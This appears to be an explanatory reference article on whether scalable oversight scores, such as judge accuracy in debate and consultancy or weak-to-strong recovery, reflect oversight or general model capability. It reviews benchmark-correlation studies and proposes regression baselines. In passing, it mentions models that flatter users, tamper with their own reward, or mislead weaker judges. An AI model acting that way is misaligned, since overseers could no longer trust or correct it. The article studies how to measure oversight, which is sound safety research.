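# Do Scalable Oversight Metrics Measure Oversight or General Model Capability?

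## What do scalable oversight scores measure, and why is that in doubt?

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor, whether a person or a smaller AI model, can give reliable judgements or training signals to a stronger AI system. Developers shape today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training reinforces the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once they cannot, training reinforces whatever looks good to them. Researchers have proposed several remedies and tested them mostly on questions with an answer key, so they usually report the percentage of correct answers. It is unclear how much this percentage reflects the supervision and how much it reflects the ability of the models involved.

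*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how the doubt arises. The experimenters recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a language model that they knew was usually but not always right, and could revise their answer. They knew little about the subjects, and questioning a model that knew more raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%. They would have averaged four points higher by copying the model's answer every time, because it scored 75% when the experimenters asked it the questions directly. The gain is therefore less clearly a success than it looks on its own.

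The experimenters chose the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four. Participants were right on 72 of the 192 occasions when copying the model led to an error, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The published totals imply that they were right about 82% of the time on the other 576. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which participants had got past the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer by probing the model in several ways. Those 40 cases, out of 768 answers, are oversight in the full sense. If the same people used a model that was right nine times in ten, their scores would presumably go up even though they were no better at catching mistakes.

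### Overseers, overseen models and protocols

In scalable oversight experiments, an overseer judges a stronger model's answers or guides its training. The overseer is a human or a weaker model, and the stronger model is called the overseen model. A protocol is the set of rules by which the two interact.

In debate, the best-known protocol, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and the overseer, called the judge, reads the exchange and picks one. Researchers hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one against an equally able opponent. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In the usual version, the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as imitating the worst case of RLHF,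 where the human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A milder version, open consultancy, lets the model argue for the answer it prefers. The law and medicine experiment above is of this type. Researchers compare all of these protocols with a baseline in which the judge answers without help. The usual score is judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly under a protocol.

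Weak-to-strong training involves no conversation. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the strong ceiling. Their score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the fraction of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong ceiling that the larger model closes when trained on the weak labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the gap.

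Ansh, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, treats the two lines of work as answers to the same problem. Researchers can strengthen the overseer until it is more capable than the system it supervises, or they can get the system to generalise correctly from a weak overseer's labels. In *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, one forum poster objects that weak-to-strong training was first of all a laboratory model of the oversight problem, and that it is odd to list it among the solutions. The objection matters little here, because researchers grade both kinds of work against an answer key.

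### Why the score is usually accuracy

The tasks that motivate scalable oversight research have no known correct answers. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human can tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked. Nobody could check the overseer's verdict on that code either, so an experiment on such a task couldn't produce a score. Experimenters therefore use questions that someone has already answered and hide the answers from the overseer.

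A common design for this is sandwiching, in which the overseen model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of experts who could check the result. Kenton and colleagues simplify the design by replacing the experts with the dataset's labels and the non-experts with weak language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose programming problems and abstract grid puzzles for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Most of the benchmarks they looked at were already too easy for current models or had unreliable labels, so they used the hardest ones left.

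Oversight experiments need sufficiently difficult questions with reliable answers. Developers need the same kind of questions to measure the general ability of new models, so the same question sets serve both purposes. GPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was introduced as material for realistic oversight experiments and is also a standard test of models' scientific ability. Kenton and colleagues use questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as oversight tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) includes both of those sets among the benchmarks it uses to calculate general capability.

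The score can also reflect what the overseer already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer both before and after the debate, because accuracy afterwards may otherwise reflect only prior knowledge. This helps account for the overseer's contribution to the score, but the overseen model's contribution is harder to remove because a protocol is supposed to use it.

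Some recent work looks instead at reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high marks without doing the task well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests whether debate reduces it when an AI model supplies the training feedback. The study still tracks accuracy, but of the model being trained rather than its judge.

### One factor under several names

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably also beat them at reading comprehension and medical questions, even though these tests share little content. Researchers describe this pattern with a general capability factor, a single quantity that varies between models and that most benchmarks partly measure. Ren and colleagues estimated it for dozens of models and found that one number per model accounted for around 70% of the variation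 in benchmark results.

When such a factor exists, a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Suppose someone calls a new test a safety test, but it ranks models in nearly the same order as a mathematics exam. The test may be well made, and its questions may be about safety, but a developer can raise the score by training a bigger model. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of treating two measures as different because they have different names when both track the same underlying quantity. Ren and colleagues suggest that parts of AI safety research commit this fallacy.

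Ren and colleagues call the practical result safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They compare this with ordinary computing, where engineers can tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as hard to separate as capability and safety are in AI, a manufacturer could present a faster machine as security research. Some safetywashing is public relations, but they also point to researchers who describe capability work in terms of safety to please funders, and to a habit of counting a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. None of this requires bad faith, since a team may believe it has improved oversight when it has only switched to a better model.

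Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability, including GPQA and the reading-comprehension set QuALITY, two of the datasets that oversight researchers use most. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined whether safety tests for AI agents also track capability, and found that the answer can depend on the choice of metric, even within a single benchmark.

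### The dispute

The case against accuracy-scored oversight work starts from the claim that developers would do this work anyway. A company that wants a model to surpass its human raters needs better feedback than those raters can give, whether or not it cares about safety. On this view, scalable oversight removes a bottleneck that every developer meets once crowdsourced labels stop being good enough. Ren and colleagues report the charge that it is "generic late-stage capabilities work", but they consider the arguments on both sides dubious and base their own conclusion on measured correlations. That conclusion is similarly critical, since they write that many of the field's methods tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

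The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* also questions, on different grounds, whether the field is "more like capabilities research". It notes that people often justify the work with the prospect of an AI chief executive, which its author thinks nobody should be trying to build. Elasky and colleagues, who work in the field, found that debate helped the judge in three of their five model pairings, the three most capable. They identify two conditions for debate to help, and concede that both "are themselves capability properties".

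Defenders of the field think the difficulty is in eliciting what a strong model already knows. Burns and colleagues argue that such a model has most of the knowledge its supervisors need from it. If it can write complicated code, for example, it should also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. A weak supervisor therefore doesn't have to teach the model these things. But a model trained on flawed labels may learn to predict what its supervisor would have said, including the errors, and a very capable model might be very good at this. Whether a strong model gives its best answer or the one its weak supervisor expects is a safety question on almost any definition of safety. Accuracy is a natural way to measure this, since a model that copied its supervisor perfectly would score no higher than the supervisor.

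Kenton and colleagues add that inaccurate feedback does harm beyond the question being judged. They cite evidence that models which learn to exploit simple flaws in their training signal, for instance by flattering the user, can progress to worse behavior, such as tampering with their own reward. They also consider it a key objective of scalable oversight that judges become more accurate as the models they oversee become more capable. If they are right, judge accuracy should correlate with model capability when a protocol works, and it makes little sense to treat that correlation as a flaw in the protocol.

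These positions are closer than they look, because someone can accept that elicitation is the safety problem and still deny that accuracy measures it. A student's accuracy depends on how much it knew and how much of that knowledge the weak labels elicited, so a later model that knows more can score higher even if the labels elicit a smaller share. PGR at least compares the student with its own ceiling, whereas judge accuracy has no such correction.

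Ren and colleagues accept some links between safety and scale. They say researchers should judge a safety technique partly by whether it ties a safety property to scale, so that later models acquire the property as they grow. A debate protocol that did this would count as a success by both their standard and Kenton's. The remaining dispute is over whether judge accuracy would have risen as much if the same judges had used the same stronger models without the protocol, for example by asking for an answer and accepting it. Recchia and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, urging researchers to test protocols against simple deference to the model.

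The answer affects where a good deal of money and effort should go. If judge accuracy rises ten points between model generations, and scaling alone would have produced nine of those points, then oversight research has contributed one, and researchers might do more good working on problems that scaling will not solve. The answer also matters if developers cite these scores as grounds for trusting a system. Elasky and colleagues point out that at least one sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, depends on debate to supply a trusted reward signal. Judges who are right because they defer to a usually correct model will be wrong when the model is wrong, and a model that is trying to mislead them can choose when to do so.

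## How does the capability-correlation test work, and what has it found?

Ren and colleagues tested whether a safety benchmark measures general capability by running it on a few dozen models and checking whether the more capable ones scored higher. They calculated a single capability score for each model from ordinary benchmarks that nobody presents as tests of safety.

### The capabilities score

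Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks. LogiQA and BBH test reasoning, and MATH and GSM8K test mathematics. MMLU, MedQA and ARC Challenge cover academic, medical and scientific knowledge, while PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA and LAMBADA mostly require common sense and an understanding of short passages. They ran these on 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, and separately on 27 base models, trained only to continue text. All were openly available and from 2024 or earlier, and the largest had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

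The results form a table, B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others, so Ren and colleagues rescale each column to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Each entry is then a model's distance above or below the benchmark's average, in standard deviations.

The next step is principal component analysis. With twelve benchmarks, each model is a point in a twelve-dimensional space, and the analysis finds the direction along which the points differ most. This direction, the first principal component, is a list of twelve weights, w₁ to w₁₂. The capabilities score of model i is the weighted sum of its results:

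Cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

The score ranks models from generally weak to generally strong. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored lowest, at −7.56. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, well above its similarly sized predecessor Llama-2 7B, at −1.86. The scores are only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool, so Ren and colleagues had to recalculate every model's score to add GPT-4o.

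When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* on a forum, a reader asked why they had not used a plain average of the rescaled results, which is a simpler method. adamk replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but that he expected an average to give very similar results. The component alone accounted for most of the variation in benchmark results, 70.8% among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

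Ren and colleagues then reversed the scales of safety benchmarks where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's scores and the capabilities scores. This correlation depends only on how the two sets of scores rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They report it as a percentage, so 77.7% means a correlation of 0.777.

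As a second check, they correlated each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used to train each model. A safety benchmark might track the capabilities score only because it resembles the twelve tests behind that score, whereas training compute doesn't come from a test. When a developer had not published a compute figure, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). This gave them estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, the capabilities score and training compute had a correlation of 96.5%, so the two measures agree closely.

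### What counts as a high correlation

For scale, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. For chat models, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They regard a safety benchmark as hardly distinct from capability if its correlation with capability is similar, and call any correlation below 40% low.

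The table shows a selection of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
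| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

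Both oversight question sets correlate with the capabilities score well above 67.5%, the average correlation between single benchmarks. Correlations with the score should be higher than that average anyway, because combining twelve benchmarks reduces noise. A stricter comparison is with the twelve benchmarks themselves, whose correlations with the score range from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA and are raised by each benchmark being part of the score. Both question sets fall within that range, so by this measure they are ordinary capability benchmarks. QuALITY correlates with the score more strongly than ten of the twelve do, even though it isn't part of the score, while GPQA correlates more strongly than only MATH.

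More capable models did worse on some safety measures, so the test doesn't find that every safety measure rewards capability. These models were more likely to repeat whatever answer the user seemed to favour, which is one of the failures that better oversight ought to prevent. They also knew more about biological weapons, as one would expect given their broader general knowledge.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of what it is inclined to do often don't. They also warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation. For example, on the bias benchmark BBQ, scores on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, had a correlation of −37.3% with capability. The correlation was 76.8% for disambiguated questions, where the text supplies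 the answer.

### What the test leaves out

Ren and colleagues got these figures by marking models' answers to GPQA and QuALITY questions, with no judge or weak supervisor involved. The 77.7% therefore describes how accuracy on GPQA rises with capability when models work alone. The researchers did not run debate, consultancy or weak-to-strong training on these questions, so the test has not covered any oversight protocol.

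The high correlation between GPQA scores and capability is also useful for oversight experiments, which need a model that knows more than its overseer. If weak and strong models did equally well on GPQA, the judge would have nothing to learn from the stronger one.

Ren and colleagues conclude from the oversight figures that current evaluations do not separate a safety property from general capability. The correlations support this conclusion. A developer who reports higher accuracy on GPQA with a newer model has given no evidence of better oversight. Ren and colleagues also conclude that many methods developed on question sets like GPQA are mislabeled capability work. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the conclusion follows only if a protocol's score correlates with capability as accuracy on its questions does.

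When questions from a capability benchmark are reused in an oversight protocol, the correlation with capability sometimes carries over, for instance if the judge simply copies the model's answer. In consultancy, however, a more capable consultant may argue more convincingly for a wrong answer and so lower the judge's accuracy. Accuracy on the same questions could then have a strong positive correlation with capability when models answer directly, but a weak or negative one under the protocol. The correlation therefore has to be measured under the protocol itself.

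### Comparing methods on a fixed model

Most oversight experiments compare protocols by keeping the judge and the overseen model the same, changing the rules of the interaction and seeing whether the judge does better. A correlation across models doesn't measure the effect of such a change. For example, if a training method added ten points to every model's score on a benchmark, the order of the models would stay the same, and so would the capabilities correlation. It therefore couldn't distinguish this method from one that achieved nothing.

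Ren and colleagues accept this for at least one metric, the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of a model's confidence estimates. They say it may work for comparing techniques on a single model, although across models it mostly follows accuracy. But they argue that researchers don't keep to such rules. Early work on how image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general ability, and later work drifted towards metrics that did not. The BBQ paper presented its disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues expect that once a metric is popular, people will use bigger models if that is the easiest way to raise it, so they prefer metrics that control for capability by design.

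This reply is about incentives and doesn't refute the logical point. If a team holds its models fixed and finds that debate beats consultancy by eight points, the correlation for GPQA is no reason to discount that result. The reply is persuasive when someone compares results from different papers or generations of models, because the models have then changed along with the method. The norm of holding models fixed doesn't always erode, either. Ren and colleagues mention that it is common practice in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

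adamk and colleagues also limit their criticism to what they call hill-climbing benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to push up, and exempt diagnostic ones that check whether a model has reached some threshold. Question sets in oversight experiments fit neither description well. Researchers do try to raise judge accuracy on them, but the thing they are trying to improve is the protocol.

### Low correlations and the choice of models

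Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned by coin toss would be uncorrelated with capability, but they would also be useless. *Safety, or Just Capability?* contains a less obvious example from R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label records of AI agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline score, which depends on how well a model identifies the unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across 20 models. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. Specificity is therefore the more promising safety metric by Ren and colleagues' test, even though a model could get a perfect score on it by labeling every record safe.

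A high correlation can also matter less if a benchmark's scores rise only slightly with capability, as a user called nostalgebraist argued in a comment on the forum post. If the strongest models beat the weakest by two points, nobody will advertise the difference as a safety breakthrough, even if the ranking closely follows capability. adamk largely agreed, and added that gains from targeted safety work on such a benchmark would usually stand out against the small effect of capability.

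Another commenter, shash42, doubted that these correlations reveal much about the benchmarks. More capable models also tend to be newer, and newer models may have received more safety training, so the correlation may partly reflect developers' training choices. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP would turn positive even if the questions stayed the same. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk replied that the authors don't claim a correlation will persist in more capable models or in models trained with new safety techniques. He sees the method as a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and thinks it makes most sense among models trained in the same way.

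Ren and colleagues' results show that the correlation can depend heavily on which models are tested. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, it was −37.3% for chat models but 30.8% for base models. The correlations for the oversight question sets are much more stable, at 80.4% for GPQA and 90.5% for QuALITY among base models. The correlation can also change over time. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models, and they think sycophancy may follow the same pattern.

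### How precise the figures are

A correlation across 26 models is an estimate, and Fisher's transformation gives a rough idea of its uncertainty. For a correlation r across n models, the quantity

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For GPQA, r is 0.777, which makes z about 1.04 with a standard error of 0.21. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.63 to 1.45, and converting its ends back into correlations gives 0.56 to 0.90. So GPQA clearly tracks capability, but 26 models cannot show whether it does so moderately or almost perfectly. For QuALITY the interval is 0.76 to 0.95.

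The uncertainty matters more near the 40% cut-off. A measured correlation of 0.40 across 26 models has a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.68, which includes both a negligible relationship and the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. It is therefore risky to label a benchmark's correlation with capability as low based on one such figure.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes ordinary correlations, and rank correlations vary somewhat more. It also assumes the models are independent, but half of the 26 chat models belong to two families, Qwen-1.5 and Llama, and models in a family share much of their training.

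Oversight experiments usually involve far fewer models. Elasky and colleagues had five pairings. With five data points, a correlation of 0.777 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anything from weakly negative to almost perfect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and a measure of how well agents avoid completing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

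### What has changed since 2024

The models behind these results are now old, but later studies have examined the same question with newer ones. The largest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It grouped benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and checked whether those in the same group ranked models alike, rather than calculating a capabilities score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group, though the correlations for privacy and unsafe behavior were negative. The overall findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. None of the study's seven safety categories is scalable oversight, so the figures for GPQA and QuALITY still come only from the 2024 models.

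Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that format predicted this better than subject matter did. GPQA and QuALITY are multiple-choice tests, as are most of the twelve benchmarks behind the capabilities score, so the shared format could explain part of their high correlation with that score. Format is unlikely to be the main cause, though. Rankings differed most between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, yet MT-Bench, which a language model grades, still had a correlation of 78.7% with the capabilities score. The correlations with compute also support this conclusion.

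*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. This fits the distinction between what models know and what they are inclined to do, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the paper measured capability with a rating from LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of that rating had a correlation of only 62.1% with their capabilities score. A noisier measure of capability tends to make any true correlation look smaller.

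Saturation is now a problem for the oversight question sets. Frontier models score so close to the maximum on GPQA that they are hard to rank. The commonly used Diamond subset has 198 questions, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. Chance would determine much of the order among models scoring between 90% and 94%, and the correlation with capability would fall even though the questions still test the same science. A saturated question set could then be mistaken for a decorrelated one. Desai and colleagues guarded against this by excluding four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one.

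A wider pool of models avoids some of the difficulty. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compares 18 models from 2024 and 2025 with reported GPQA scores from 28% to 77%, a range over which GPQA still separates models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead looks at how models solve questions that they all get right. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. The method did badly at the start of 2025, when the judges predated reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) and underestimated the new models.

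The capabilities score has the same weakness. GPT-4o already scored 100% on COPA, 95.8% on PIQA and 94.4% on ARC Challenge when Ren and colleagues tested it in 2024, so these benchmarks are of little use for measuring the strongest models. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a possible replacement, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. Researchers can use it to compare old and new models even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. They can also use published results to include closed models, which Ren and colleagues mostly left out.

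Such an index still reduces many abilities to one number. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which used it to study how academic papers represent AI capabilities, repeats Epoch's warning that specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. The study also repeated its analysis with two other capability measures. Two of its three main findings held on both, and the third held on only one, so a result can depend on the index. Anyone using Epoch's index to test an oversight question set would need to remove that set from the index first, because otherwise the correlation would partly compare the questions with themselves.

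## How can the test be applied to a score that depends on two models?

Ren and colleagues could correlate GPQA scores with capability because each score belonged to one model, but judge accuracy doesn't belong to a single model. If a small model judges debates between two copies of a large one and picks the right answer 70% of the time, that figure depends on the judge, the debaters and the rules of debate.

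Researchers need a capabilities score for both models in each pair, and they have to vary the two separately. Crediting the score to one model and running the old test isn't enough. Suppose a laboratory always has last year's best model oversee this year's. Both models improve every year and judge accuracy probably rises with them, so it will correlate strongly with the capability of either. Researchers couldn't tell from this correlation whether the judges got better at judging or the debaters gave them more accurate answers to copy.

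### Three slopes

The overseer slope is the change in the score as the overseer becomes more capable, with the overseen model and the protocol held fixed. It will usually be positive, because an overseer that knows more gets more questions right with or without help. A flat slope could mean either that the protocol is making up for the overseer's weakness, which is the aim of scalable oversight, or that the overseer has stopped contributing. A negative slope would mean that more capable overseers do worse, for instance because they overrule correct answers that a weaker overseer would have accepted.

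*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the overseer contributes very little. Two strong models that disagree about a question look for the source of their disagreement, and either may switch to the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge that behaves like this gets nearly the same score however capable it is. With one pair of strong models held fixed, the protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two groups of stronger judges, so debate seems to have the steeper overseer slope.

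The overseen slope is how much the score changes as the overseen model becomes more capable while the overseer stays the same. If it is positive, the stronger model may be explaining its answers better or exposing more of its opponent's mistakes. The overseer may also just be copying a model that is right more often. A negative slope suggests that stronger models are better at misleading the overseer, or that their mistakes are harder to spot.

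A flat overseen slope can be desirable if the overseen model is trying to defeat the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied four games of this sort. They recommend designing oversight so that overseers gain a lot from general ability and their opponents gain little.

The gap slope is the change in the score as the capability gap widens. It is the most relevant of these relationships to future systems, which may be far more capable than anyone who supervises them. A negative slope means oversight gets worse as the gap widens. But the gap can widen because the overseen model improves or because someone substitutes a weaker overseer. These changes may have opposite effects on the score, so a plot of the score against the gap alone can be misleading.

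### Is a positive overseen slope a defect?

The overseen slope is the nearest equivalent of the original capabilities correlation, and by that test a strongly positive slope would count against a protocol. But Kenton and colleagues hope for a positive slope, and if judges became less accurate whenever the debaters improved, debate wouldn't scale.

Ren and colleagues can reply that researchers should work on problems that persist as models grow. If stronger models make judges more accurate anyway, that improvement doesn't need a research programme.

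The reply is right only if the score would have risen anyway, without debate. Suppose judge accuracy under debate rises from 70% to 80% when newer models replace the debaters. If a judge who simply asks the model for its answer and accepts it also goes from 70% to 80%, scale explains the gain. If that judge stays at 70%, perhaps because the newer model is no more truthful with its overseer, debate has turned the debaters' extra ability into better judgments. Ren and colleagues would also count this as a success, adding only that researchers can turn to other problems once such a technique is in wide use.

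The reply is also weaker when the overseer is a person. New models don't make an unaided person more accurate, so they can help only through a protocol or the person's trust in them. Trust works as long as the model gives its best answer, and accuracy on ordinary test questions is poor evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't. Researchers therefore have to compare a positive overseen slope with the slope they would get without the protocol, because a positive slope is not in itself a defect or a success.

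### A regression for pairs

A simple regression can make this comparison. The one below is this reference's own and does not come from any of the studies cited. Each overseer answers the questions alone and then again under a protocol with each overseen model. Its score is

S = a + b·C + P·(d + e·G)

Here C is the overseer's capabilities score, G is the capability gap, and P is 1 with the protocol and 0 without it. The coefficient a is the score of an unaided overseer whose capabilities score is zero, which is the average for the models used to calculate it. The other coefficients have these meanings:

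- b is the number of points an unaided overseer gains for each extra unit of capability.
- d is the number of points the protocol adds when the two models are equally capable.
- e is the change in the protocol's contribution for each unit by which the gap widens.

d does not affect the capabilities correlation, because it is the same for every pair. As the overseen model's lead grows, the protocol helps more if e is positive and less if e is negative. With a negative e, the benefit eventually falls to zero. For example, if d is 10 and e is −2, this happens at a gap of five.

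Suppose a is 60, b is 4, d is 3 and e is 2. An overseer with a capabilities score of −1 gets 56% alone. Paired with an overseen model that scores 2, so that the gap is 3, it gets 56 + 3 + 6 = 65%. Replacing the overseen model with one that scores 3 raises this to 67%. Keeping the original overseen model and replacing the overseer with one that scores 0 also gives 67%. But the protocol contributes 11 points in the first case and 7 in the second, because the better overseer gets 60% alone. Someone who saw only the final accuracy could not tell these improvements apart.

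The gap is the overseen model's capability, A, minus C. Substituting this into the equation gives the score under the protocol as

S = (a + d) + (b − e)·C + e·A

The overseen slope is therefore e and the overseer slope is b − e. With the numbers above, both are 2. Widening the gap by one unit raises the score by two points if the overseen model has improved but lowers it by two if the overseer has got worse, so the regression must include the overseer's capability as well as the gap.

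Straight lines are only an approximation. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Engels and colleagues allow for flat stretches where models are too weak to play a game or have already mastered it. Replacing the percentage with the log-odds of a correct answer would remove the upper limit but not solve the other problems.

The regression also assumes that the overseen model has no effect on the baseline, which is true if the overseer answers the questions alone. This assumption is false in experiments like those of Elasky and colleagues, where the judge has to decide whether the stronger model's answer is correct even in the simplest baseline. They cite earlier work that found larger models' outputs harder to critique. With such a baseline, the equation needs a separate term for the overseen model's capability when P is 0.

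### Why the regression needs a second baseline

An overseer who always copies the overseen model provides no oversight, but this regression would make copying look like a successful protocol. If the line a + b × capability describes how well any model answers alone, the copying overseer scores

a + b·A = a + b·C + b·G

This is the regression with d = 0 and e = b. Copying therefore produces a gain whenever the overseen model is stronger than the overseer, and the gain grows with the gap between them. Researchers hope to see the same pattern from a good protocol.

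Subtracting the copying score from the protocol's score leaves d + (e − b)·G, which is what the protocol adds beyond copying. In the earlier example, the protocol raised the overseer from 56% to 65%, but copying would have given 68%. With those coefficients, the protocol beats copying only when the gap is below 1.5. A protocol would beat copying at any gap if e equaled b and d were positive. Its lead would grow with the gap if e were above b, but that is unlikely because less capable overseers would then score higher with the same overseen model.

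Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study would have done better by copying the model than they did by questioning it. Jiang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their judges averaged 19.6% alone and 62.1% under the new protocol, a gain of 42.5 points. But the experimenters had kept only questions on which exactly one of the two strong models was right at the start. Tossing a coin between the two initial answers would therefore have scored 50%, slightly above the 49.2% that judges averaged under debate. Always taking the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6%. The new protocol beat that policy with one pair of models, by 67.6% to 64.9%, but fell well short with the other, by 56.5% to 64.4%. At least in the first case, the discussion between the strong models seems to have added something, though the judge contributed almost nothing.

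Comparing a protocol with copying becomes less useful as models improve. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that blind trust, which they call OpenTrust, would beat genuine protocols when strong models are mostly truthful. If the overseen model is right 97% of the time, even a perfect protocol can beat copying by only three percentage points. An experiment would need very many questions to measure differences that small.

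The alternative is a deception condition, in which the overseen model sometimes argues for a wrong answer on purpose. If there are two possible answers and the experimenters assign the wrong one half the time, a copying overseer scores 50% however capable either model is. Its overseen slope is zero, so copying can't explain a positive slope in that condition. Reporting accuracy separately for the two assignments also helps, because a copying overseer gets everything right when the model argues for the right answer and everything wrong when it doesn't, while an overseer who distrusts everything does the reverse. Jiang and colleagues did not include a deception condition. They assume that the strong models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both their protocol and debate.

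### Partial correlation

The regression estimates what a protocol adds. A related question is whether a protocol's score predicts anything else about oversight once capability is taken into account. Suppose that judge accuracy under debate has a correlation of 0.70 with the share of deliberately planted errors that the same judges catch. That looks like evidence that debate scores measure vigilance, but capable models may simply do well on both. Partial correlation removes the part of each score that a straight line on capability can predict, and correlates what is left. For scores x and y and capability z, the formula is

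r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

If both scores have a correlation of 0.80 with capability, the partial correlation between them is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Most of their apparent agreement therefore came from capability.

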